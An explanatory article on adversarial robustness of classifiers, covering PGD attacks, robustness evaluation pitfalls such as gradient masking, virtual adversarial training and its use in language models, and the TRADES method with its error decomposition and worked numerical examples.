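# TRADES and Virtual Adversarial Training: Accuracy, Robustness and the Effect of Adding a Second Defence

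## What are adversarial examples, and how is robustness to them measured?

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) and TRADES are two methods for training a classifier, a model that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Both penalise the model when a small change to the input shifts its prediction. VAT was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, while TRADES was designed to help a classifier stay accurate when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. An input that is misclassified because of such an alteration is called an adversarial example.

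The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which found that a carefully chosen change to an image, too faint for a person to see, could shift a network's prediction to almost anything. A network that recognises objects well should ignore such a change, because it does not alter what the image shows. The same altered images also tended to cause errors in networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces the subject with a network that labels one photograph "panda" and then mislabels a second photograph that looks identical.

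*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes neural networks' vulnerability mainly to their largely linear behaviour. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An image has thousands of input values, so changing each one imperceptibly in the direction that favours a wrong answer can change the total substantially.

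### The perturbation budget and CIFAR-10

Measuring robustness requires a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x whose true class is y. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to a class other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The budget means little without a stated norm, the rule for measuring size. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others.

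Most of the evidence on TRADES and related methods comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Each pixel has three colour channels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255.

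The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each of an image's 3,072 numbers change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, that allows a change of only about 2.3 levels per number. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted both budgets in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. They note that the field chose such limits so that the true class should stay the same, and that resistance to these small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense. For example, rotating a photograph of a dog can change the pixel values by far more than the budget allows, even though the photograph still shows the same dog.

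### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations.

On an early copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a network trained without any defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at 8/255. The attack found a harmful perturbation for every test image that the network had classified correctly.

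Defences have since closed part of the gap. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 98 RobustBench models for this setting, which date from 2018 to 2024, and found an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

### Projected gradient descent

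Trying every permitted perturbation is hopeless, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), and it needs a number to push upwards. That number is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. In the ℓ∞ setting PGD works as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
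2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It gives, for each input value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every input value by a fixed step α in its loss-raising direction.
4. If any value has moved further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

(The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs; the procedure is descent on the negative of the loss.)

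Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes a score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and turns it into a probability for the correct class with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For some input the score is 1.386, so the probability is 0.8 and the clean loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Both weights are positive, so lowering either input lowers the score and raises the loss. With steps of 0.04, PGD lowers both inputs by a total of 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, which the projection reduces to 0.1. The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, to 0.686, which lowers the probability to about 0.665 and raises the loss to 0.408.

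The prediction is still correct because the probability remains above one half. The attacker would need a budget of just under 0.2 (1.386 divided by 7) to flip it. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the largest possible drop in the score is 0.1 times 5, the length of the weight vector (3, 4). The score could therefore fall by 0.5 instead of 0.7.

In this example, a single large step would have found the same worst point, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere. Deep networks are nonlinear, so the best direction changes from point to point, and several small steps usually work better than one large one.

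### Plain adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training inputs small. They proposed to make the average worst-case loss small instead:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

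Here L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch, updates the weights on the perturbed images with their true labels, and repeats with the next batch. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives this formula as the common starting point of recent methods.

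For the two-input classifier, plain adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss, here 0.408, while ordinary training minimizes the clean loss, here 0.223. The two can produce different weights. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at a score reduced by ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), so shrinking the weights lowers it whenever the clean score falls by less than this reduction does. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weight on an input that helps only a little on clean data but lets the attacker lower the score a lot.

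Adversarial training updates the weights as if the attacked image were fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, so they relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher losses.

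A wide residual network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Adversarial training also takes several times more compute, because each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations for the attack.

VAT and TRADES change what the trainer penalises. Both compare the model's prediction on the original input with its prediction on a perturbed one, TRADES alongside an ordinary classification loss. Comparing two predictions takes a measure of distance between probability distributions, and both methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same classes it is

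KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of P and Q. If P gives two classes 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.511 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.368. The formula does not use the true label, so a penalty of this kind can also use unlabelled data.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

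A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure and can only fall as attacks improve. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

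A network's true robust accuracy is infeasible to compute at useful sizes; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving for some inputs that no perturbation within the budget can fool the network, but this bound is often far too low. Attacks give an upper bound, and occasionally the two nearly meet. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) cite a proven lower bound of 93.32% for one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measure an upper bound of 93.96%. The leading CIFAR-10 models have no such tight bounds, so comparisons between them rely on attacks.

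That makes the choice of attack decisive, and authors who test their own defence have little incentive to choose a strong one. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to take the choice away. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that shortens its own steps when progress stalls, run on the cross-entropy loss
- the same procedure on a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, which stays the same if all scores grow by a common factor
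- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision
- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the model's output scores and uses no gradients

A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published deterministic models, and for all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues had released fell comparatively little, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

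### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The large drops are usually caused by gradient masking, where harmful perturbations still exist but the gradients no longer guide the attacker to them. Scale alone can cause this. Multiplying the weights and the constant of the two-input classifier by 100 leaves every decision unchanged, and a perturbation of 0.2 still flips the prediction. But the score is now 138.6, the probability of the correct class differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁶⁰, and a computer's standard arithmetic rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. PGD started at the original input therefore never moves, and the classifier appears robust.

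Something close to this happened with a real CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under all four parts of AutoAttack. The network's gradients were zero at almost every input value, and simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not been fooled by much.)

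Other defences break gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on broken gradients. These seven used operations with no usable derivative, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and the other partially. The paper judged that plain adversarial training does not have this problem.

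They also listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model's internals beat attacks with it, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, a larger budget does not bring more successes, and an unlimited budget does not defeat the classifier. These signs help catch a bad evaluation, but their absence is weak evidence of a good one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of gradient masking show none of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on its own, longer checklist.

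Each defence also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 almost every new defence came with such a test, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack written for an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

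AutoAttack is automated, so its scores deserve more trust for some models than for others. Croce and colleagues therefore limit their leaderboard to classifiers that have informative gradients, give the same output each time, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Many of the components that researchers add to an adversarially trained network randomise the input or adjust it by optimisation before classification. For those combinations, robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone is weak evidence, and an adaptive attack on the whole system provides much stronger evidence.

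## How does virtual adversarial training work, and what does it do to clean accuracy?

VAT is a method for reducing overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Like other regularisers, it adds a term to the loss that favours simpler or steadier models. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) designed this term to encourage smoothness, meaning that the predicted class probabilities change little when the input changes little. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) restated the method in *Virtual Adversarial Training* and extended the experiments to CIFAR-10.

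Earlier regularisers added random noise to the inputs to make the network's predictions smoother. Networks trained that way often stayed very sensitive to small changes in a few directions, which adversarial examples exploit. VAT therefore finds the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive and smooths the network in that direction.

### A penalty that needs no label

The adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues searches for the perturbation that most lowers the probability of the true class, so it needs labelled images. VAT uses the model's current prediction in place of the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. If the model gives an image 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", those probabilities serve as a "virtual" label, and VAT searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from them.

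Write p(x, θ) for the class probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to input x, and θ̂ for the weights at the current step of training, which the method treats as constants. The virtual adversarial perturbation is

r_vadv = the r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL( p(x, θ̂) ‖ p(x + r, θ̂) )

and the penalty for that input, which the 2017 paper calls local distributional smoothness (LDS), is

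LDS(x, θ) = KL( p(x, θ̂) ‖ p(x + r_vadv, θ) )

A high LDS means the prediction is easy to disturb, though the 2015 paper gives LDS the opposite sign. The gradient with respect to the trainable weights θ acts only through the perturbed prediction, so each update pulls that prediction towards the clean one, which serves as a fixed target. Miyato and colleagues found in 2015 that this worked better than letting the gradient act on both.

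The full objective combines this penalty with ordinary classification:

minimise over θ: the average of −ln p(true class) over the labelled inputs + α × the average of LDS over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled

Virtual adversarial training has two settings. The budget ε limits how far the search may move from each input, and α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the classification loss.

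Virtual labels can be wrong: if the model confidently classifies a truck as a ship, the penalty trains it to repeat that mistake on nearby inputs. Miyato and colleagues argue that the model's predictions are close to the true distribution when there are many labelled examples. When there are few, the method relies on those examples to correct the predictions for nearby inputs.

### Finding the worst direction cheaply

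The penalty contains a maximisation that would be slow to solve separately for every image. The shortcut in both papers replaces it with one extra gradient computation. Let D(r) be the KL divergence between the predictions at x and at x + r, with the weights fixed.

1. **The gradient at the original input is zero.** D(0) is zero because the two predictions are then equal, and D is never negative. The point r = 0 is therefore a minimum, where the slope vanishes. A gradient attack on D that started exactly at the original input would never move.
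2. **The second-order term governs.** For small r, D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. It describes how sharply D curves upwards in each direction.
3. **The worst direction is the top eigenvector.** Among all vectors of length ε, rᵀHr is largest along the eigenvector u with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. So r_vadv ≈ εu, and the penalty is about ½ε²λ₁.
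4. **Power iteration approximates u.** Computing eigenvectors directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, and 3,072 cubed is about 29 billion for a single CIFAR-10 image. Power iteration starts instead from a random unit vector d, multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length one. Each repetition turns d further towards u.
5. **A finite difference replaces H.** The product Hd is approximately the gradient of D at a tiny step ξd, minus the gradient at zero, divided by ξ. The gradient at zero vanishes, so the gradient at ξd is enough. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients, supplies it in one pass, and nobody has to write out H.

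With a single power iteration, the perturbation is ε times the normalised gradient of D at ξd. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶. Each weight update then takes three backpropagations, one each for the search, the penalty and the classification loss. Plain adversarial training needs more than twice as many.

The two-input classifier from the previous section, with weights w = (3, 4) and a probability p of 0.8 for the correct class, shows the steps in numbers. For a logistic model, H equals p(1 − p) times the matrix wwᵀ. Here p(1 − p) is 0.16, so

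H = [1.44 1.92; 1.92 2.56]

The eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the weights. Starting from d = (1, 0), one multiplication gives (1.44, 1.92), which rescales to exactly (0.6, 0.8). With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the estimated penalty is ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.020.

The exact divergence depends on which way the perturbation points. Moving 0.1 towards the decision boundary lowers the score by 0.5 and the probability to 0.708, which gives a divergence of 0.022. Moving 0.1 away from the boundary gives 0.018. The quadratic approximation gives the same value for both directions, because u and −u have the same curvature. The random starting vector determines which direction the algorithm takes, so about half the time it steps away from the boundary and makes the classifier more confident. An attacker who knows the label would always step towards the boundary.

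### Why the strength depends on α times ε²

With this estimate, the penalty term in the objective becomes ½αε²λ₁, averaged over the inputs. Halving ε and quadrupling α leaves it unchanged. In the example, a budget of 0.05 with α = 4 again gives 0.020. For small budgets, therefore, only the product αε² needs tuning. Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and searched over ε.

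This equivalence fails for larger budgets. With ε = 1 the estimate for the example is 2.0, while the exact divergence is 2.42 towards the boundary and 0.78 away from it. The two settings then have separate effects, so a thorough search has to vary both.

The VAT penalty is also small at small budgets because the divergence grows with the square of ε, whereas the loss on the true label grows roughly in proportion to ε. The same ℓ2 budget of 0.1 raises the worst-case loss on the true label from 0.223 to 0.345, an increase of 0.122, but gives a VAT penalty of 0.022.

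### Random perturbations as a control

The 2017 paper tests whether any small perturbation would regularise as well as the worst one by comparing VAT with random perturbation training. This method keeps the same penalty but skips the power iteration, so r is a random vector of length ε.

In theory, a random perturbation should have much less effect than the worst one of the same size. The average of rᵀHr over random directions is ε² times the mean eigenvalue of H. In the two-input example, using a random direction instead of the worst one halves the average penalty, to 0.010. In an image with 3,072 inputs and one dominant eigenvalue, a random perturbation would have about one three-thousandth of the effect of the worst one. Random perturbation training can partly compensate with a larger budget, and on MNIST Miyato and colleagues searched budgets up to 50 for random perturbation training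 and up to 5 for VAT.

Random directions also make the updates noisier, and that alone could explain a worse result. The 2017 paper tested this on MNIST by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations per update and choosing the best α for the random method. This reduced the noise to about VAT's level early in training, but VAT still did better, so the choice of direction evidently matters apart from its effect on noise.

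### The original results

The CIFAR-10 results come from 2017 and from convolutional networks that were ordinary even then. With all the training labels and a network that already used dropout (a regulariser that switches off random units during training), the test errors were:

| Training | Test error | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout only | 6.67% | 93.33% |
| Random perturbation training | 6.30% | 93.70% |
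| VAT | 5.81% | 94.19% |

VAT raised clean accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, and random perturbations gave a little under half of that. Each average covers three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.07 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Better architectures raised accuracy more than VAT did. The same paper lists errors of 4.62% for a 1,001-layer ResNet and 3.46% for a 190-layer DenseNet, both without VAT.

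VAT helped more when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, VAT had an error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random perturbation training. Random perturbation training also smooths predictions on the unlabelled images, so the 3.69-point gap measures the benefit of choosing the perturbation direction adversarially instead of at random, not the total benefit over a network with no smoothing penalty.

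The 2015 experiments compare VAT with ordinary training, on easier data. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, an ordinary network had an error of 21.98% and VAT one of 2.33%. With 1,000 labelled images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the error fell from 43.21% to 24.63%. The ordinary networks were trained only on the labelled images, so these gains reflect both the penalty and the tens of thousands of extra unlabelled images that VAT used.

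Using more power iterations to search for the worst direction did not reduce error. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a larger network, one, two and four iterations gave errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. Miyato and colleagues infer that the top eigenvalue of H was far larger than the next one, and they warn that other data or models may differ. Quick convergence is also to be expected because a classifier with ten classes has at most nine independent ways to change its probabilities. H therefore has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and a single multiplication by H removes every other direction.

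### Why a small budget helps and a large one over-smooths

In the logistic formula, the penalty is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With the same weights and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the estimated penalty is 0.031 at a probability of 0.5 and only 0.001 at 0.99. Inputs near the decision boundary contribute most, so training can lower the total penalty by moving the boundary to a region with few inputs. Unlabelled images help locate such regions.

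Moving the boundary in this way improves clean accuracy if similar inputs usually belong to the same class. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (Qi and Luo, 2019) describes it as a general principle of learning from unlabelled data that a good model keeps its boundary out of areas where the data are dense. The 2017 paper illustrates this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the boundary ran through clusters of points, where the penalty was high. VAT then pushed it into the gaps, and the model gave the unlabelled points the label of their cluster.

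This benefit is limited because the penalty can conflict with the labels. If two inputs of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, some points are within ε of both. The penalty is low only if the prediction at those points is close to the predictions for both inputs, which requires the two predictions to be similar even though the labels differ. A model that gives every input the same probabilities has a penalty of zero but is useless as a classifier. Miyato and colleagues noted in 2015 that several regularisers can achieve high smoothness by flattening the model everywhere, which reduces accuracy.

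In the 2017 experiments on SVHN and CIFAR-10, test performance improved as the perturbation budget ε grew to a best value, then worsened. Above that value, the perturbed images looked so unnatural that smoothing over them didn't help. The best ε for CIFAR-10 was still large enough to produce images "on the verge of total corruption". It isn't comparable with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, because the experiments first transformed the pixel values to remove the correlations between them, which changes the distances between images.

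### The authors' own robustness test

Miyato and colleagues also tested whether VAT makes a network harder to fool. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, generated virtual adversarial examples from each, and had both networks classify both sets. For perturbations of length around 1, which visibly corrupted the image but left the object recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer errors, even on examples generated from the other network.

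At still larger perturbations, the VAT network changed its predictions, while the ordinary network more often kept the original label. According to the paper, this is a point in VAT's favour, because an image damaged beyond recognition should no longer get its original label.

The test used only perturbations from VAT's own procedure, the kind the VAT network was trained to withstand. This procedure is a weak attack because it takes a single step, relies on an approximation around the original input, ignores the true label and may move the input away from the decision boundary. Accuracy on these perturbations is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. PGD, which later studies used against VAT-style training, is a stronger test.

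### VAT in language models

Words can't be changed by a small amount the way pixel values can. Language models convert each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed those numbers instead in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed spread, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that a perturbation of length ε had little effect.

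VAT lowered the test error from 7.39% to 5.91% on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Scaled random noise helped less. Miyato and colleagues wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any actual word and an attacker can normally change only the words.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a smoothness penalty of this type when fine-tuning BERT, a pre-trained language model with 110 million parameters. They credited the idea to both VAT and TRADES, and summed the KL divergence in both orders. SMART also limits how far each update may move the model's predictions. Clean accuracy on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 84.5% to 85.6%. Without the smoothness penalty it was 84.8%, so the penalty accounts for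 most of the gain.

The gain on RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 training examples, was much larger, from 63.5% to 71.2%. But SMART reached 70.8% there with only the limit on updates and 71.2% with only the smoothness penalty, so little of the 7.7-point gain depended specifically on VAT-style smoothing.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the penalty into pre-training, where the model learns to fill in missing words. They used α = 10 because several words often fit the same gap, so the model's own prediction is a useful alternative to the word in the training text as a target. Each step with the penalty took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, so they also trained a standard BERT for longer to match the total time.

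| Test set | BERT | BERT, equal training time | BERT with VAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary), accuracy | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (ordinary), F1 score | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| ANLI (adversarial), accuracy | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, F1 score | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |

The F1 score measures the overlap between the model's answer to a reading question and the reference answer. On the ordinary sets, the penalty raised F1 by about one point compared with the model trained for the same amount of time.

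**Results on adversarial data.** The gains on the adversarial sets were larger, at 2.3 and 4.2 points. ANLI consists of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to each passage. The questions are fixed, and no one searches for a perturbation that defeats the model under test, so the scores are not robust accuracy in the sense used for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Such a search can reduce accuracy far more. Liu and colleagues cite an attack that replaced words in Yelp reviews and cut a BERT model's accuracy from 95.6% to 6.8%, but they tested robustness only on fixed datasets.

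Later work has used the method for both purposes. *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022) uses the SMART penalty to help translation models keep more of their general ability as they specialise. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classes VAT as a defence, contrary to the intention stated in 2016. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), which proposes a new text defence, still includes TAVAT, a variant that sets perturbations word by word, as one of its baselines.

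*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies the penalty to the reinforcement learning of models that read both images and text. An adversary perturbs the embedding of the instruction within an ℓ2 budget, and the KL penalty keeps the model's output close to its output on the original instruction. This is meant to keep the model stable when a user rewords a request. Unlike in VAT, the perturbation is chosen to lower the model's reward, so finding it requires the correct answer.

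Adversarial training of chat models can resemble virtual adversarial training but work differently. The method in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) also perturbs inputs and includes a KL term, but its search for perturbations uses a specified harmful answer and a specified refusal as labels. Its KL term compares the model with an earlier version of itself on ordinary prompts to preserve its general abilities, and does not smooth the response to a perturbation.

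VAT's main attraction as a defence for language models is that it takes relatively little compute. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) places it among regularisers that usually need less compute than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks.

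## How does TRADES work, and how much clean accuracy does it give up?

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's prediction, as VAT does, but it searches with PGD and allows perturbations as large as an attacker's. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) derived the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* from a formula that splits a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. On CIFAR-10, their two main models had clean accuracies of 88.64% and 84.92%, compared with 95.29% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

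### Natural error and boundary error

The theory covers two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign, so it is right when f(x)y is positive. Zhang and colleagues define three error rates:

- The natural error, R_nat, is the probability that the classifier gets an unaltered input wrong. It equals 1 minus the clean accuracy.
- The robust error, R_rob, is the probability that it gets some input within ε of the original wrong. It equals 1 minus the true robust accuracy.
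- The boundary error, R_bdy, is the probability that it gets the original right but changes its prediction somewhere within ε.

These rates satisfy

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

To prove this, sort the inputs into three cases.

1. The classifier gets x wrong. This input counts towards the natural error. It also counts towards the robust error, because an attacker may leave x unchanged. It does not count towards the boundary error.
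2. The classifier gets x right, but the sign of f changes somewhere within ε. The score f(x) has the same sign as y, so the score at the other point has the wrong sign. This input counts towards the robust error and the boundary error only.
3. The classifier gets x and every point within ε right. This input counts towards none of the three.

Every input therefore adds the same amount to both sides, so averaging over all inputs gives the identity. The argument holds for any data and any classifier, including one with ten classes.

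Zhang and colleagues then construct an example in which lowering one part of the error raises the other. The input is a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Stripes of width ε divide this interval, and their true class alternates between negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes, with 0.05 in a negative stripe and 0.15 in a positive one.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
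|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always predicts "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that follows the stripes classifies every unaltered input correctly, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, and no perturbation changes its answer, so its robust error is also one half, the lowest any classifier can reach here.

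The example shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it does not show that they do for photographs. Its stripes are only as wide as the perturbation budget, so the perturbation changes the true class along with the prediction. Researchers chose the usual CIFAR-10 budget so that this should not happen.

### An upper bound that a trainer can minimise

Gradient descent can't minimise these error rates directly, because a small change to the weights usually leaves every prediction unchanged. Training usually minimises a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y) instead, which is large when the score f(x) has the wrong sign and shrinks as the score grows in the right direction. Examples include the hinge loss, max(1 − f(x)y, 0), and the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

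A surrogate loss φ needs to favour the right prediction. If an input is positive with probability η, a score of α has an average loss of ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α). The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest achievable average loss is strictly higher when α is restricted to zero or the wrong sign.

For the hinge loss with η = 0.8, the best score is 1, with an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Among scores of zero or below, the best is 0, with an average loss of 1. The gap is 0.6, so the hinge loss passes the test at this η. A function ψ gives this gap for each value of |2η − 1|, which measures how strongly the input favours one class. If the gap is not a convex function of |2η − 1|, ψ is the largest convex function below it. For the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t, which matches the example because 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

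Write R*_nat for the lowest natural error that any classifier could have, R_φ(f) for the average surrogate loss of f, and R*_φ for its lowest possible value. The main theorem is

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + the average of [ the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ]

It holds for every data distribution, every classifier and every λ > 0, as long as φ is calibrated and never negative, and φ(0) ≥ 1.

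The first term on the right bounds the excess natural error, using a result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe on calibrated losses. The second term bounds the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues count every input within ε of the decision boundary, including those the classifier already gets wrong, which can only raise the total. For each such input, some x′ makes f(x)f(x′) zero or negative. The surrogate is at least 1 when this product is zero or negative, so its average is at least the share of inputs near the boundary. Dividing the product by a positive λ does not change its sign, so the bound holds for any positive λ.

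The bound is loose for two reasons. It counts an input twice if the input is both misclassified and near the boundary. Its left side also measures robust error against the best natural error, R*_nat, which may be lower than any robust classifier can reach. In the striped example, R*_nat is 0 and the lowest robust error is one half, so training cannot bring the right side below one half.

### What the tightness theorem guarantees

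Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". They support this with a second theorem, which assumes that φ also tends to zero for large scores. Under that assumption, for any value from 0 to 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the excess robust error has that value and the two sides of the bound are almost equal. Therefore, no smaller bound of this form holds in every case.

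The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bound is close for a particular network trained on CIFAR-10. In the university lecture *Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang (2025) likewise says that the upper bound holds for any distribution, but the matching lower bound holds only for some distribution, classifier and λ.

The proof uses a very special case in which the data consist of two points and the classifier predicts "negative" for everything. A constant prediction has no boundary error, so all the excess error is natural error, and a small enough λ makes the penalty almost vanish. The construction therefore shows that the first term can be tight, but it does not test whether the penalty closely measures boundary error.

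Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound on a network that separates the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007. They took this as evidence that the bound is tight, but the network's robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to approximate.

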